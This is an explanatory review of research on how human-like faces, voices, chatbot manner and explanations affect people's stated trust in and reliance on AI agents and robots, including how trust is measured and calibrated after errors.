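# How human-like design and explanations affect trust in AI agents, and what happens to that trust after errors

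## What trust in an AI agent is and how experiments measure it

Psychologists, computer scientists and engineers have studied for decades how people decide whether to depend on machines. Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, meaning AI systems that advise, recommend or act for a person, such as chatbots, robots and film recommendation systems. Users can seldom check how reliable these agents are, so they judge them partly by cues such as a face, a voice, a warm manner or a stated reason for the advice.

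A designer can give an agent a face or have it explain its advice without making it any more accurate. People may then report more trust in the agent, follow more of its advice, or both. Any extra advice they follow may be right or wrong. An experiment that records only one of these outcomes does not show whether the others occurred.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when they stand to lose something if the result is wrong. Reliance is whether the person then accepts the agent's advice, adjusts towards it or rejects it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argues that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller but leave it off because engaging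 it takes more effort than it saves.

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI agent, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires a trustee with good will or commitments. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply that even if this is right, whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

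Psychologists commonly distinguish cognitive trust from affective trust. Cognitive trust is trust in an agent's ability, based on evidence that it is competent and reliable. Affective trust is trust in its good will and rests more on feeling. The two overlap, since someone can also conclude from evidence that an adviser is honest. The distinction still matters for design because a warm voice carries no information about accuracy and would presumably influence affective trust. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that affective trust matters more with human-like agents that people use regularly, and cognitive trust matters more when the stakes are high.

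Human-like design means the features a designer adds to make an agent resemble a person. Anthropomorphism means a user attributing human traits to the agent. Human-like design may not lead users to anthropomorphize an agent, and those who do may not trust it more. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of an agent with one of two bodies, a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and one of four voices that differed in how human they sounded. Body and voice each changed how human-like the agent seemed, but neither had a significant effect on trust. Participants only watched the videos and never had to act on what the agent said, so the result applies only to the trust people reported.

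An explanation is either a stated reason for a particular recommendation or a description of how the system produces its recommendations.

More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance follows the agent's actual reliability. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. User A accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. User B accepts 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. User C knows that the agent is right 80% of the time, so accepts a random 80% of the recommendations.

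| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 90% | 78% | 80% |
| Correct final answers, if every question has two options | 74 | 86 | 68 |

User A accepts more advice than user B and may well report more trust, but A accepts 18 errors and B accepts 6. On two-option questions, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, A finishes with 74 correct answers and B with 86. A would have got 80 by accepting every recommendation. User C accepts advice exactly as often as the agent is right on average, but does worst because C can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Lee and See use a separate term, "resolution", for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A cue that simply raises trust helps people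 who were rejecting good advice, but it would help user A only if it made wrong recommendations easier to spot.

Calibration also changes over time, because users see agents make mistakes. A trust violation is an event, usually an error, that falls short of what the user expected. Trust in an agent is more resilient if it falls less from its own starting level when the agent's performance worsens. Trust repair is anything the agent does after an error to restore trust, such as apologising.

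### Four measures and what each misses

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate statements such as "The system is reliable" on a numbered scale, then average the ratings. Everett and colleagues point out that one widely used scale includes both that item and "The system has integrity", so a single score combines ability with good will. Researchers also differ over what they are asking about. Of the 45 questionnaire studies that Aquilino and colleagues reviewed, 13 gave no clear definition of trust. All but two of the 45 measured at least one cognitive attribute, such as competence, while only 24 measured an affective one, such as benevolence. This is a problem for research on human-like design because a questionnaire about competence could miss a change in perceived warmth. Questionnaires also don't record whether participants acted on the system's advice.

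A second method measures what people do. The participant answers a question, sees the agent's answer and may then revise. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the agent's answer. It improves on a plain agreement rate, which also counts cases where the participant had already given the agent's answer before seeing it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on reliance and object to both measures because neither accounts for whether the agent was right.

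About half of those experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 to fix this. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always switches scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, which a switch rate alone would not show.

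Papers differ even in how they count overreliance. If the person and the agent both start out wrong and the person stays wrong, an older but still common method counts that as overreliance. Schemmer's measures exclude such cases because nothing shows that the advice influenced the person. The strictest method counts only cases where people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. The rate was about 7%, even though the AI improved performance overall.

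When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves as well as whether they move. The usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses 100, the agent advises 140 and the final answer is 130, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. Zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33.)

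*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) interprets the weight *w* that people give advice by assuming they average it with their own estimate in proportion to how precise they think each is. Under that assumption, a weight of *w* implies that they regard the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own first estimate. The ratio is 3 at a weight of 0.75 and 1 at a weight of 0.5. Moving halfway towards the advice is generally sensible when it is well meant and independent of one's own guess, but people typically move only about 30% of the way, according to Rosbach and colleagues. They do the same with human advisers, so a low weight on an agent's advice is not by itself evidence that people distrust machines.

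Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a first guess of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103 give a weight of 3. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice. Researchers often force values outside the range from 0 to 1 into that range, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strongly the advice influenced people. A larger limitation, which switch rates share, is that the measure doesn't show whether following the advice made the answer more accurate. If someone moves from 100 to 130 after advice of 140, the weight is 0.75 whether the true value is 150, which makes the change an improvement, or 95, which makes it a serious mistake.

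In the trust game, which comes from experimental economics, one player receives money and may send some of it to a second player. The experimenter usually multiplies the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The amount sent is the measure of trust, which has the advantage that misplaced trust costs the sender real money. Several researchers have made an AI agent the second player. Everett and colleagues note that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the sender is relying on. The game also tests whether people expect fair treatment, which is closer to good will than to ability. A generous transfer to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of whether the same person would, or should, take its medical advice.

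Another weakness of the behavioural measures is that the laboratory task differs from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the agent's, but many people who consult a chatbot don't have an answer beforehand. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, or may concern a matter with no agreed answer, such as a relationship. This makes accepted errors much harder to count than in a set of 100 recommendations that are each clearly right or wrong.

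### When stated trust and behaviour part ways

The choice of measure matters because questionnaires do not reliably predict behaviour. Everett and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions: some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, while others call AI moral advisers less trustworthy than human ones but revise their judgements about as much in response to either.

Experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found an especially wide gap between how reliable people rated an assistant and how often they followed it. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant built on a large language model. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In one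 experiment, people rated an assistant that had been wrong all four times at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed it on 61% of the final questions, far more often than the rating alone would suggest. Participants had some reason to follow it, because the final question was the one they had felt least sure about and the assistant was sometimes right on it.

In another experiment, the final question was one that the participant had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. When participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% followed the assistant with a perfect record and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants therefore adjusted to the assistant's record only when they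 were told the correct answers. The 67% had good reason to trust the assistant, but that trust led them to abandon a correct answer they had been confident in.

Trust and reliance can differ because people also rely on an agent for reasons unrelated to trust. Ibrahim and colleagues list several, such as saving time or finding out what the agent can do. Self-confidence matters too, since a person who trusts an agent only moderately may still rely on it if they trust their own judgement even less. Experiments can account for this by measuring several things at once. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, measures trust with a seven-point question and also records whether participants agreed with the system's verdict and whether they flagged errors in its reasoning.

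### Reading the numbers

Researchers usually compare results measured on different scales, such as a seven-point rating and a weight of advice, by using the effect size *d*. This is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. A *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 in the algorithm group and 0.30 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by roughly 0.36 gives a *d* of 0.42, a little under medium.

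A different sample of 202 people would have produced a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, typically calculated so that 95% of repeated studies would produce a range containing the true value. With 202 people split equally into two groups, the standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.70 around the estimate of 0.42. An interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect. A meta-analysis narrows the range by pooling the effect sizes of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. But those experiments may measure different things, and an average of questionnaire results and switch rates may hide the fact that a design raises the trust people report without changing how they act.

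### Two views of how people judge machines

The best-known explanation for why a face or a friendly manner would affect trust in a machine is that people apply to machines the social rules they apply to one another, an idea called "computers are social actors". In a 1992 Stanford talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass reported experiments in which even people who knew computers well applied these rules. For instance, they considered a computer's praise of itself less valid than praise from another source. In a 1996 paper on computers as teammates, Nass and colleagues cited evidence that people are also polite to computers, rating a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) described these responses as mindless, meaning that people can behave as though a machine has feelings without believing that it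 does.

The rival view, which comes from research on automation, is that people judge machines by different standards than they judge other people. They care more about whether a machine works, and does so consistently, than whether it is benevolent. Haresamudram and colleagues trace both traditions and report that attempts to replicate the social findings have had mixed results. Some critics suspect that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar.

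The experiment by Logg and colleagues counts against the simplest form of the social view, because people gave identical advice more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Jones and colleagues found something similar when they compared language-model advisers with human ones. When the language model had a perfect record rather than a mixed one, the share of people who followed it rose from 55% to 90%. For human advisers, the share went from 45% to 51%, which was not a reliable difference. This comparison is less controlled than Logg's, because the model's messages were about four times as long and the human advisers were ordinary participants who may not have known how to defend a right answer.

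Neither result rules out that people apply social rules to machines, and Lee and See, who approached the question from automation research, accepted that people respond to technology socially. The disagreement is about how much those responses matter when people make decisions. If they matter a lot, a face or a warm voice should raise trust much as it would between people, whatever the agent's accuracy. If people judge machines mainly as machines, trust should depend heavily on the agent's record and little on its face.

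## Human-like faces, bodies and voices

On average, people trust a robot more when it looks or acts more like a person. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 187 effects from 78 studies and found a medium advantage for human-like robots across all kinds of outcomes (*d* = 0.50). For trust alone, the estimate was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 1.24. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a random person who met the more human-like robot would report more trust than a random person who met the plainer one about 70% of the time, with an interval from 56% to 81%. However, people did not consistently perform their tasks better with the human-like robots.

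The effects also varied between studies far more than chance would produce (high heterogeneity). The interval from 0.22 to 1.24 describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the effects of particular designs vary more widely. A company that gives its robot a face therefore can't count on the average gain of 0.73 and may see no gain.

Roesler and colleagues found that human-like features improved behaviour only when they served the task, which explains part of the variation. For instance, a robot that looks at the part it is about to pick up shows a co-worker what it will do next, whereas painted eyes do not. Similarly, when an agent gives advice, some cues are decorative and only make it resemble a person, while others are informative and help show whether a given piece of advice is right, as when the agent sounds hesitant only if it is unsure.

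An older meta-analysis found much smaller effects. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism*, pooled 25 studies of computer interfaces with and without a human-like character on the screen. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variance in results, and making the character behave more realistically mattered even less. Questionnaire ratings changed more than behaviour did. The correlations were 0.16 for ratings and 0.09 for performance, according to Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*. Those are equivalent to a *d* of about 0.32 and 0.18. (Pak and colleagues convert the second correlation to 0.008% of the variance, but the square of 0.09 is 0.8%.)

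The most recent pooled estimate is closer to Roesler's. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would be a *d* of about 0.6. The link was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and stronger for agents in a servant's role than for those that worked as partners. Appearance and personality mattered more outside organisations, but voice mattered more inside them. A 2021 meta-analysis of robots, chatbots and other AI agents also found a positive effect, according to Haresamudram and colleagues, whose own experiment found no effect of body or voice on trust.

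Yee's figures may be smaller because the ratings covered much besides trust and the on-screen characters of the time were crude. This is more likely than an explanation based on the difference between on-screen faces and physical robots, since Zhou's result for agents without bodies is evidence against that. Correlations between how human-like an agent seems and how much people trust it may also overstate the effect of design, because people who already like the agent may rate it highly on both.

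### The uncanny valley

Roesler and colleagues excluded studies of the uncanny valley, so their average may not hold for the most realistic robots. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the idea in 1970, based on his own experience rather than data. He suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look almost but not quite human. People then find them eerie, and liking drops sharply, forming a valley on a graph of liking against human-likeness. Liking recovers only when a robot is indistinguishable from a person.

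*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, supports the first part of the curve. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the rating scale. The analysis could not test the drop because hardly any robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness. Some individual studies have found a valley and others have not. Samples were also small, with a median of 21 people. The meta-analysis measured liking rather than trust, and someone who finds an android creepy may still believe the information it gives.

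### A submarine aid with three voices

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of decorative and informative cues, in an experiment with a simulated submarine periscope. In the earlier work it builds on, human-like features often raised the trust people reported but seldom changed what they did. For example, it cites studies of a bomb disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot, none of which found an effect on behaviour. In an investment game, players preferred robots with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them.

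Carter and colleagues asked 98 undergraduates to classify 96 ships by type (warship or merchant) and by heading. An aid named SAM offered an answer for each ship. Participants accepted that answer or entered their own, then immediately learned whether they were right. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and never right in fog, for an overall accuracy of 50%. When SAM was wrong, it got either the type or the heading wrong, never both. The experimenters warned participants that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, but did not say how often it failed.

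Some participants saw SAM as a humanoid robot, and the others saw a camera lens. The robot picture was the one that 50 online workers had judged the most competent and trustworthy of ten. SAM also had one of three voices, all made from recordings of the same man. The first was a monotone. The second used the falling pitch of a statement for one part of the answer and the rising pitch of a question for the other, at random. The third used a rising pitch for any part that was wrong and a falling pitch for any part that was right. The experimenters explained this to the participants who heard the third voice and had them practise until they could tell the two pitches apart.

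To measure calibration, the researchers used a score called *d*′ ("d-prime", unrelated to the effect size *d*):

*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0, whether they accept 20% of it or 90%. Accepting 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice gives a score of about 2.1. A score of 4.5 corresponds to accepting roughly 99% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice.

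| | Monotone | Random pitch | Informative pitch | Camera lens | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated human-likeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| Stated trust | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Calibration (*d*′) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 | 2.87 | 3.06 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (of 7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 | 5.17 | 5.36 |

The informative voice had a very large effect on calibration, while the voice with random pitch had almost none, even though participants found it much more human-like than the monotone. So a voice can make an agent seem more human without helping people spot its mistakes.

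The humanoid picture had no measurable effect on stated trust or calibration. For each measure, the data were about four times as probable if the picture made no difference as if it made one (a Bayes factor of about four), which is moderate evidence of no effect. The final analysis had 93 people, and by the standard approximation the interval around the zero difference in stated trust runs from a *d* of about −0.4 to 0.4. This makes an effect of 0.73 unlikely, but one the size of Yee's is still possible. It is also uncertain whether the picture made the aid seem more human-like, because participants rated the humanoid no more human-like than the lens. In a follow-up, 17 people who saw both images did rate the humanoid higher, but nobody in the main experiment saw both. Both versions also had a man's name and a human voice, so the experiment compared two fairly human-like aids.

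The results on stated trust are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Participants clearly reported more trust in the informative voice than in the monotone one. The random-pitch voice scored about halfway between them, and its Bayes factors against each were close to 1, meaning that the data could not settle either comparison. It scored higher than the monotone voice by a *d* of about 0.4, but each voice had only about 31 participants. Random pitch may well have raised stated trust somewhat without changing calibration.

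### Whether a human-like cue has to be informative

Carter and colleagues explain their results with their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, which treats trust as a person's confidence that they can predict when a machine will fail. People form an expectation and adjust it as they see how the machine performs. In this model, a human-like feature improves calibration only if it gives users information that helps them predict errors. A face might raise trust at first, because users assume that something human-like has human abilities, but the effect should fade as they see how the machine performs. In an earlier study the researchers cite, novices reported more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, until they understood what the robots could do.

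If trust is confidence in one's predictions, part of the theory is true by definition, because information that improves predictions is bound to improve trust. Trust is more often defined as willingness to depend on the agent, and in that sense better predictions may not improve it. For example, a person who knows exactly when an aid will fail may be unwilling to depend on it at all.

The experiment also can't show whether the human-like part of the cue mattered, because it didn't include an informative cue that wasn't human-like, such as a monotone SAM with an amber light beside the doubtful part of the answer. The monotone was neither human-like nor informative, the random pitch was human-like but uninformative, and the third voice was both human-like and informative. Carter and colleagues accept that any medium could carry the information, but suggest that a human-like one has the advantage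 of being intuitive. They didn't test this, and their participants needed training to use the cue. Another study they cite, in which a shrugging cartoon figure showed drivers that a semi-automated car was uncertain, has the same gap. Drivers trusted the car more and calibrated their trust better with the figure than without it, but the figure added information as well as human form.

SAM's pitch was also never wrong, so a participant who followed it could have caught every error. The gain in calibration is therefore close to the largest that such a cue could produce. An agent that detected its own errors less reliably would help less, and one that sounded sure when it was wrong could do harm. The prediction that people would learn to use the cue over time has weaker support. From the first 16 ships to the last 16, *d*′ rose by 0.69 with the informative voice and by 0.50 with the monotone,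 and the overall analysis favoured a model in which people learned the same amount whichever voice they heard.

Among the experiments in which human-like design increased trust, the hardest for this account to explain is one by Pak and colleagues, from the early years of smartphones. They gave 30 questions about managing diabetes to 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83, none of whom had the disease. A third of each group had no help. The rest used a simulated phone app that was right on 20 of the 30 questions. The app showed a picture of either gears or a smiling young woman doctor, with identical text. Participants could agree or disagree with the app's suggestion, and could first look at the other possible answers, which took 30 seconds.

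Among the students, average trust was 5.40 out of 7 with the doctor and 4.46 with the gears. Older people reported trusting both versions about equally, but both age groups relied more on the app when it showed the decorative picture of the doctor. The researchers scored reliance in each response from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once without checking). The doctor raised the average score from 2.98 to 3.29 among students and from 3.09 to 3.34 among older people.

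This counts against the idea that decoration affects only first impressions, because the picture still made a difference over the 30 questions as a whole, even though participants learned the right answer after each one. But the doctor did not make people significantly more accurate. They answered 65% to 66% of the questions correctly with the doctor and 62% to 63% with the gears, compared with about half without the app. Agreeing with the app every time would have scored 67%. The extra reliance did no harm because the app was more accurate than its users, but there is no sign that they became better at catching its errors. The result therefore agrees with Carter and colleagues on calibration. Each combination of age and app had only 15 people, so the effect sizes are very uncertain.

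Researchers often cite a 2014 driving experiment as evidence that human-like design builds trust. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The voice used nearly the same script that the experimenter read aloud to the group with the unnamed self-driving car. Participants filled in a questionnaire after a first drive. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable.

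Iris scored higher than the unnamed self-driving car on a combined measure of trust (*d* = 0.48), but the trust people reported did not differ significantly between the two. The difference came from what the researchers called behavioural trust (*d* = 0.68), which combined the rise in heart rate after the crash with observers' ratings of how startled each driver looked. These measures indicate how calm drivers were, but don't show whether they would leave the car in control for longer or take over when it went wrong. Drivers also blamed Iris less for the crash, but the other vehicle had caused it. Neither self-driving car made a mistake, so the experiment could not measure calibration or whether human-likeness protects trust after an agent's own errors. De Visser and colleagues studied that second question in 2016.

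### Robots that gave random advice

People may follow an agent so readily that its appearance has little further effect. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments built around a mock drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. They repeated this task 12 times. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its opinions were random, and they never found out which answers were right.

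In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. These changes lowered their accuracy from 72% to 54% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance, in the second. Accuracy fell because participants' initial answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

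The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room with an animated version of it on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often people gave way. That fits a meta-analysis of 34 studies by Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), which did not cover trust but found that physical presence made no significant difference to how human-like or engaging people found robots.

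The second experiment varied human-likeness more widely. The first robot had a humanoid body, gestures and facial expressions, and responded aloud to participants' choices. The second was a machine with a camera, and it gave the same spoken responses. The third looked like the second but communicated only through a text box after a spoken introduction. When the robot disagreed, people changed their answers in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of cases respectively. Responding aloud therefore added three or four percentage points, and the humanoid design added nothing further. Because the third robot also spoke at the start, the comparison may understate the effect of a voice.

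Human-likeness had a mixed effect on confidence. People who kept their answer lost about 11 points of confidence on a 100-point scale when the humanoid disagreed and 7 when the plainest robot did. But those who changed their answer gained more confidence from the plainest robot than from the humanoid. Participants rated all three robots as highly intelligent, with no significant differences, and those who thought a robot more intelligent deferred to it more often. This deference looks more like trust in a machine's competence than a response to its social manner.

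Holbrook and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether an agent seems suited to the job. People expect a machine to be good at sorting images, whether or not it has a face. On this view, a human-like body might matter more for tasks such as negotiating or judging someone's intentions. Holbrook's participants also had no way of learning that the advice was worthless. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an assistant's record only when they were told the correct answers, so the lack of feedback probably explains much of the deference in Holbrook's experiment. Because there was no feedback, the experiment also can't show whether the small effect of talking back would have worn off with experience.

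### Household robots and voice assistants

A human-like body does seem to affect stated trust when the job is more social than sorting images, such as caring for a child or a pet. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) examined how willing people would be to let a robot look after belongings, personal information such as passwords, or living beings. In three experiments, presenting a humanoid robot as male, female or neutral made no difference. The third experiment added a non-humanoid robot with mechanical appendages, according to The Debrief. People were less willing to trust it than the humanoid robots with any of these.

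Participants saw the non-humanoid robot as less intelligent and less likeable, which statistically accounted for their reluctance to trust it with objects or information. For children and pets, the reluctance was explained by the robot seeming less likeable and less alive. This fits the idea that people look for different qualities in an agent for different jobs. But participants were only stating what they would be willing to do, and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. The third experiment also used just one non-humanoid robot, and people may have disliked that particular machine. In an earlier thesis, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Krishnamurthy found that human-likeness affected trust only when the differences were extreme, which may be why the mild differences between the humanoids had no effect.

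A likeable voice may also affect how people think about risks unrelated to the quality of an agent's answers. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) reports that Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues analysed survey data from 277 users of voice assistants, which include Siri and Alexa. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates how well a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations between survey answers. In their proposed chain, human-like qualities make an assistant more enjoyable, and enjoyment makes users see less security risk and feel less inclined to give the product up. Human-likeness did not lower perceived risk directly.

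The survey can't establish the causal claim in the headline because it didn't assign users to a human-like or robotic voice. The results are also consistent with people who already enjoy their assistant describing it as more human-like and worrying about it less. The survey also measured perceived risk, not whether users behaved less safely. If the proposed chain is right, though, the voice is a decorative cue in the strict sense, because a pleasant voice doesn't indicate who can access the recordings.

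## Warm and human-like conversation in chatbots

A text chatbot has no voice and often no face, but its writing can still make it seem human. Designers add cues that are usually decorative, such as names, emojis, an informal tone, follow-up questions and expressions of sympathy. Klein notes in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) that this is a common way to make people more willing to use chatbots.

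*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) first studied what makes a chatbot seem human. In this study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

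Yet when the researchers asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories that the researchers themselves found hard to apply. When two of them independently sorted a sample of 100 answers, their average agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because many categories were rare.

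### An experiment in six countries

The researchers then used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot. They randomly assigned 2,400 people to the versions, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The versions differed in two ways. Half had a human-like presentation, with a human emoji as a picture, a local first name (Alex in English), an informal tone, and replies that varied in length and speed. The other half had a robot emoji and gave quick, uniform replies. Separately, half were sociable, meaning they were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The rest were factual and kept to the task.

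On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both features 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither (95% interval 0.25 to 0.52). Presentation alone added 0.20 points and sociable conversation alone added 0.18, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The features had no significant effect on how competent, intelligent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

People also sent either more messages or longer ones to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25). The paper describes this measure as the number of messages in its text, but as their average length in a figure caption. The chatbot itself also wrote more in this version, and the researchers suspect that users were partly responding in kind.

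The researchers measured trust with a game that each participant played with the chatbot. They gave each participant 100 points, convertible into real money, and tripled any points the participant sent to the chatbot. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002).

A non-significant difference can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size. They ruled out a *d* of 0.20 or more in either direction. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.12, far below the average of 0.73 that Roesler and colleagues found for trust in robots. Self-reported trust in questionnaires did not rise significantly either.

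This is good evidence that a friendlier manner did not make people entrust more money to this chatbot, but weaker evidence about trust in general. The experimenters told participants that the chatbot was trying to win as many points as possible for itself, and anyone who took that literally should have sent nothing, however pleasant the chat. The conversation was also just a few minutes of small talk, so people had no reason to learn whether the chatbot's information was reliable. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues accept that the result may not hold when people want medical or financial advice. They also note that all four versions used the same model, whose default style is sociable, so even the plain version may have seemed fairly friendly.

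### Differences between countries

The pooled result could hide effects that cancel out. In Brazil, human-like design raised reported trust, and participants also wrote more and were more willing to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version that combined a human-like presentation with factual conversation lowered reported trust and willingness to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. The researchers conclude that design choices that build trust in some populations may undermine it in others.

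The evidence for this is only suggestive. Each version had about 100 people per country, enough to reliably detect a *d* of 0.40 but not the small effects that manner seems to have. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and they estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, 108 estimates in total. Even if manner had no effect at all, about five of these would be expected to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation in Brazil, where several results point the same way, but those results are not independent evidence, because people who like a chatbot tend to rate it well on every question.

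The design also may not have worked in every country. The version with both features seemed significantly more human-like in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The samples were too small for this to show that the design failed in those last three countries. But if it did, their results can't show whether seeming more human affects trust.

Countries differed more clearly in how human the chatbot seemed to begin with. In the first study, ratings averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States (*d* of nearly 0.6). The researchers formed the two groups after seeing the ratings, which exaggerates the gap, and people in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United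 States, but with only ten countries, the correlation of 0.52 could be due to chance.

These starting points don't explain the differences in the second study. The design might have had little effect in Egypt and India because the chatbot already seemed very human to users there. But Brazil also started high and still responded to the design, while Japan did not respond despite starting low. The researchers suggest that Japanese users are used to human-like machines and quickly notice when one seems inauthentic, but they did not test this.

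### What users infer from a chatbot's manner

Psychologists who study how people judge one another often separate warmth (friendliness and good intentions) from competence (the ability to act on those intentions). If users apply the same distinction to chatbots, a friendly manner might make a chatbot seem human without making it seem more likely to be right.

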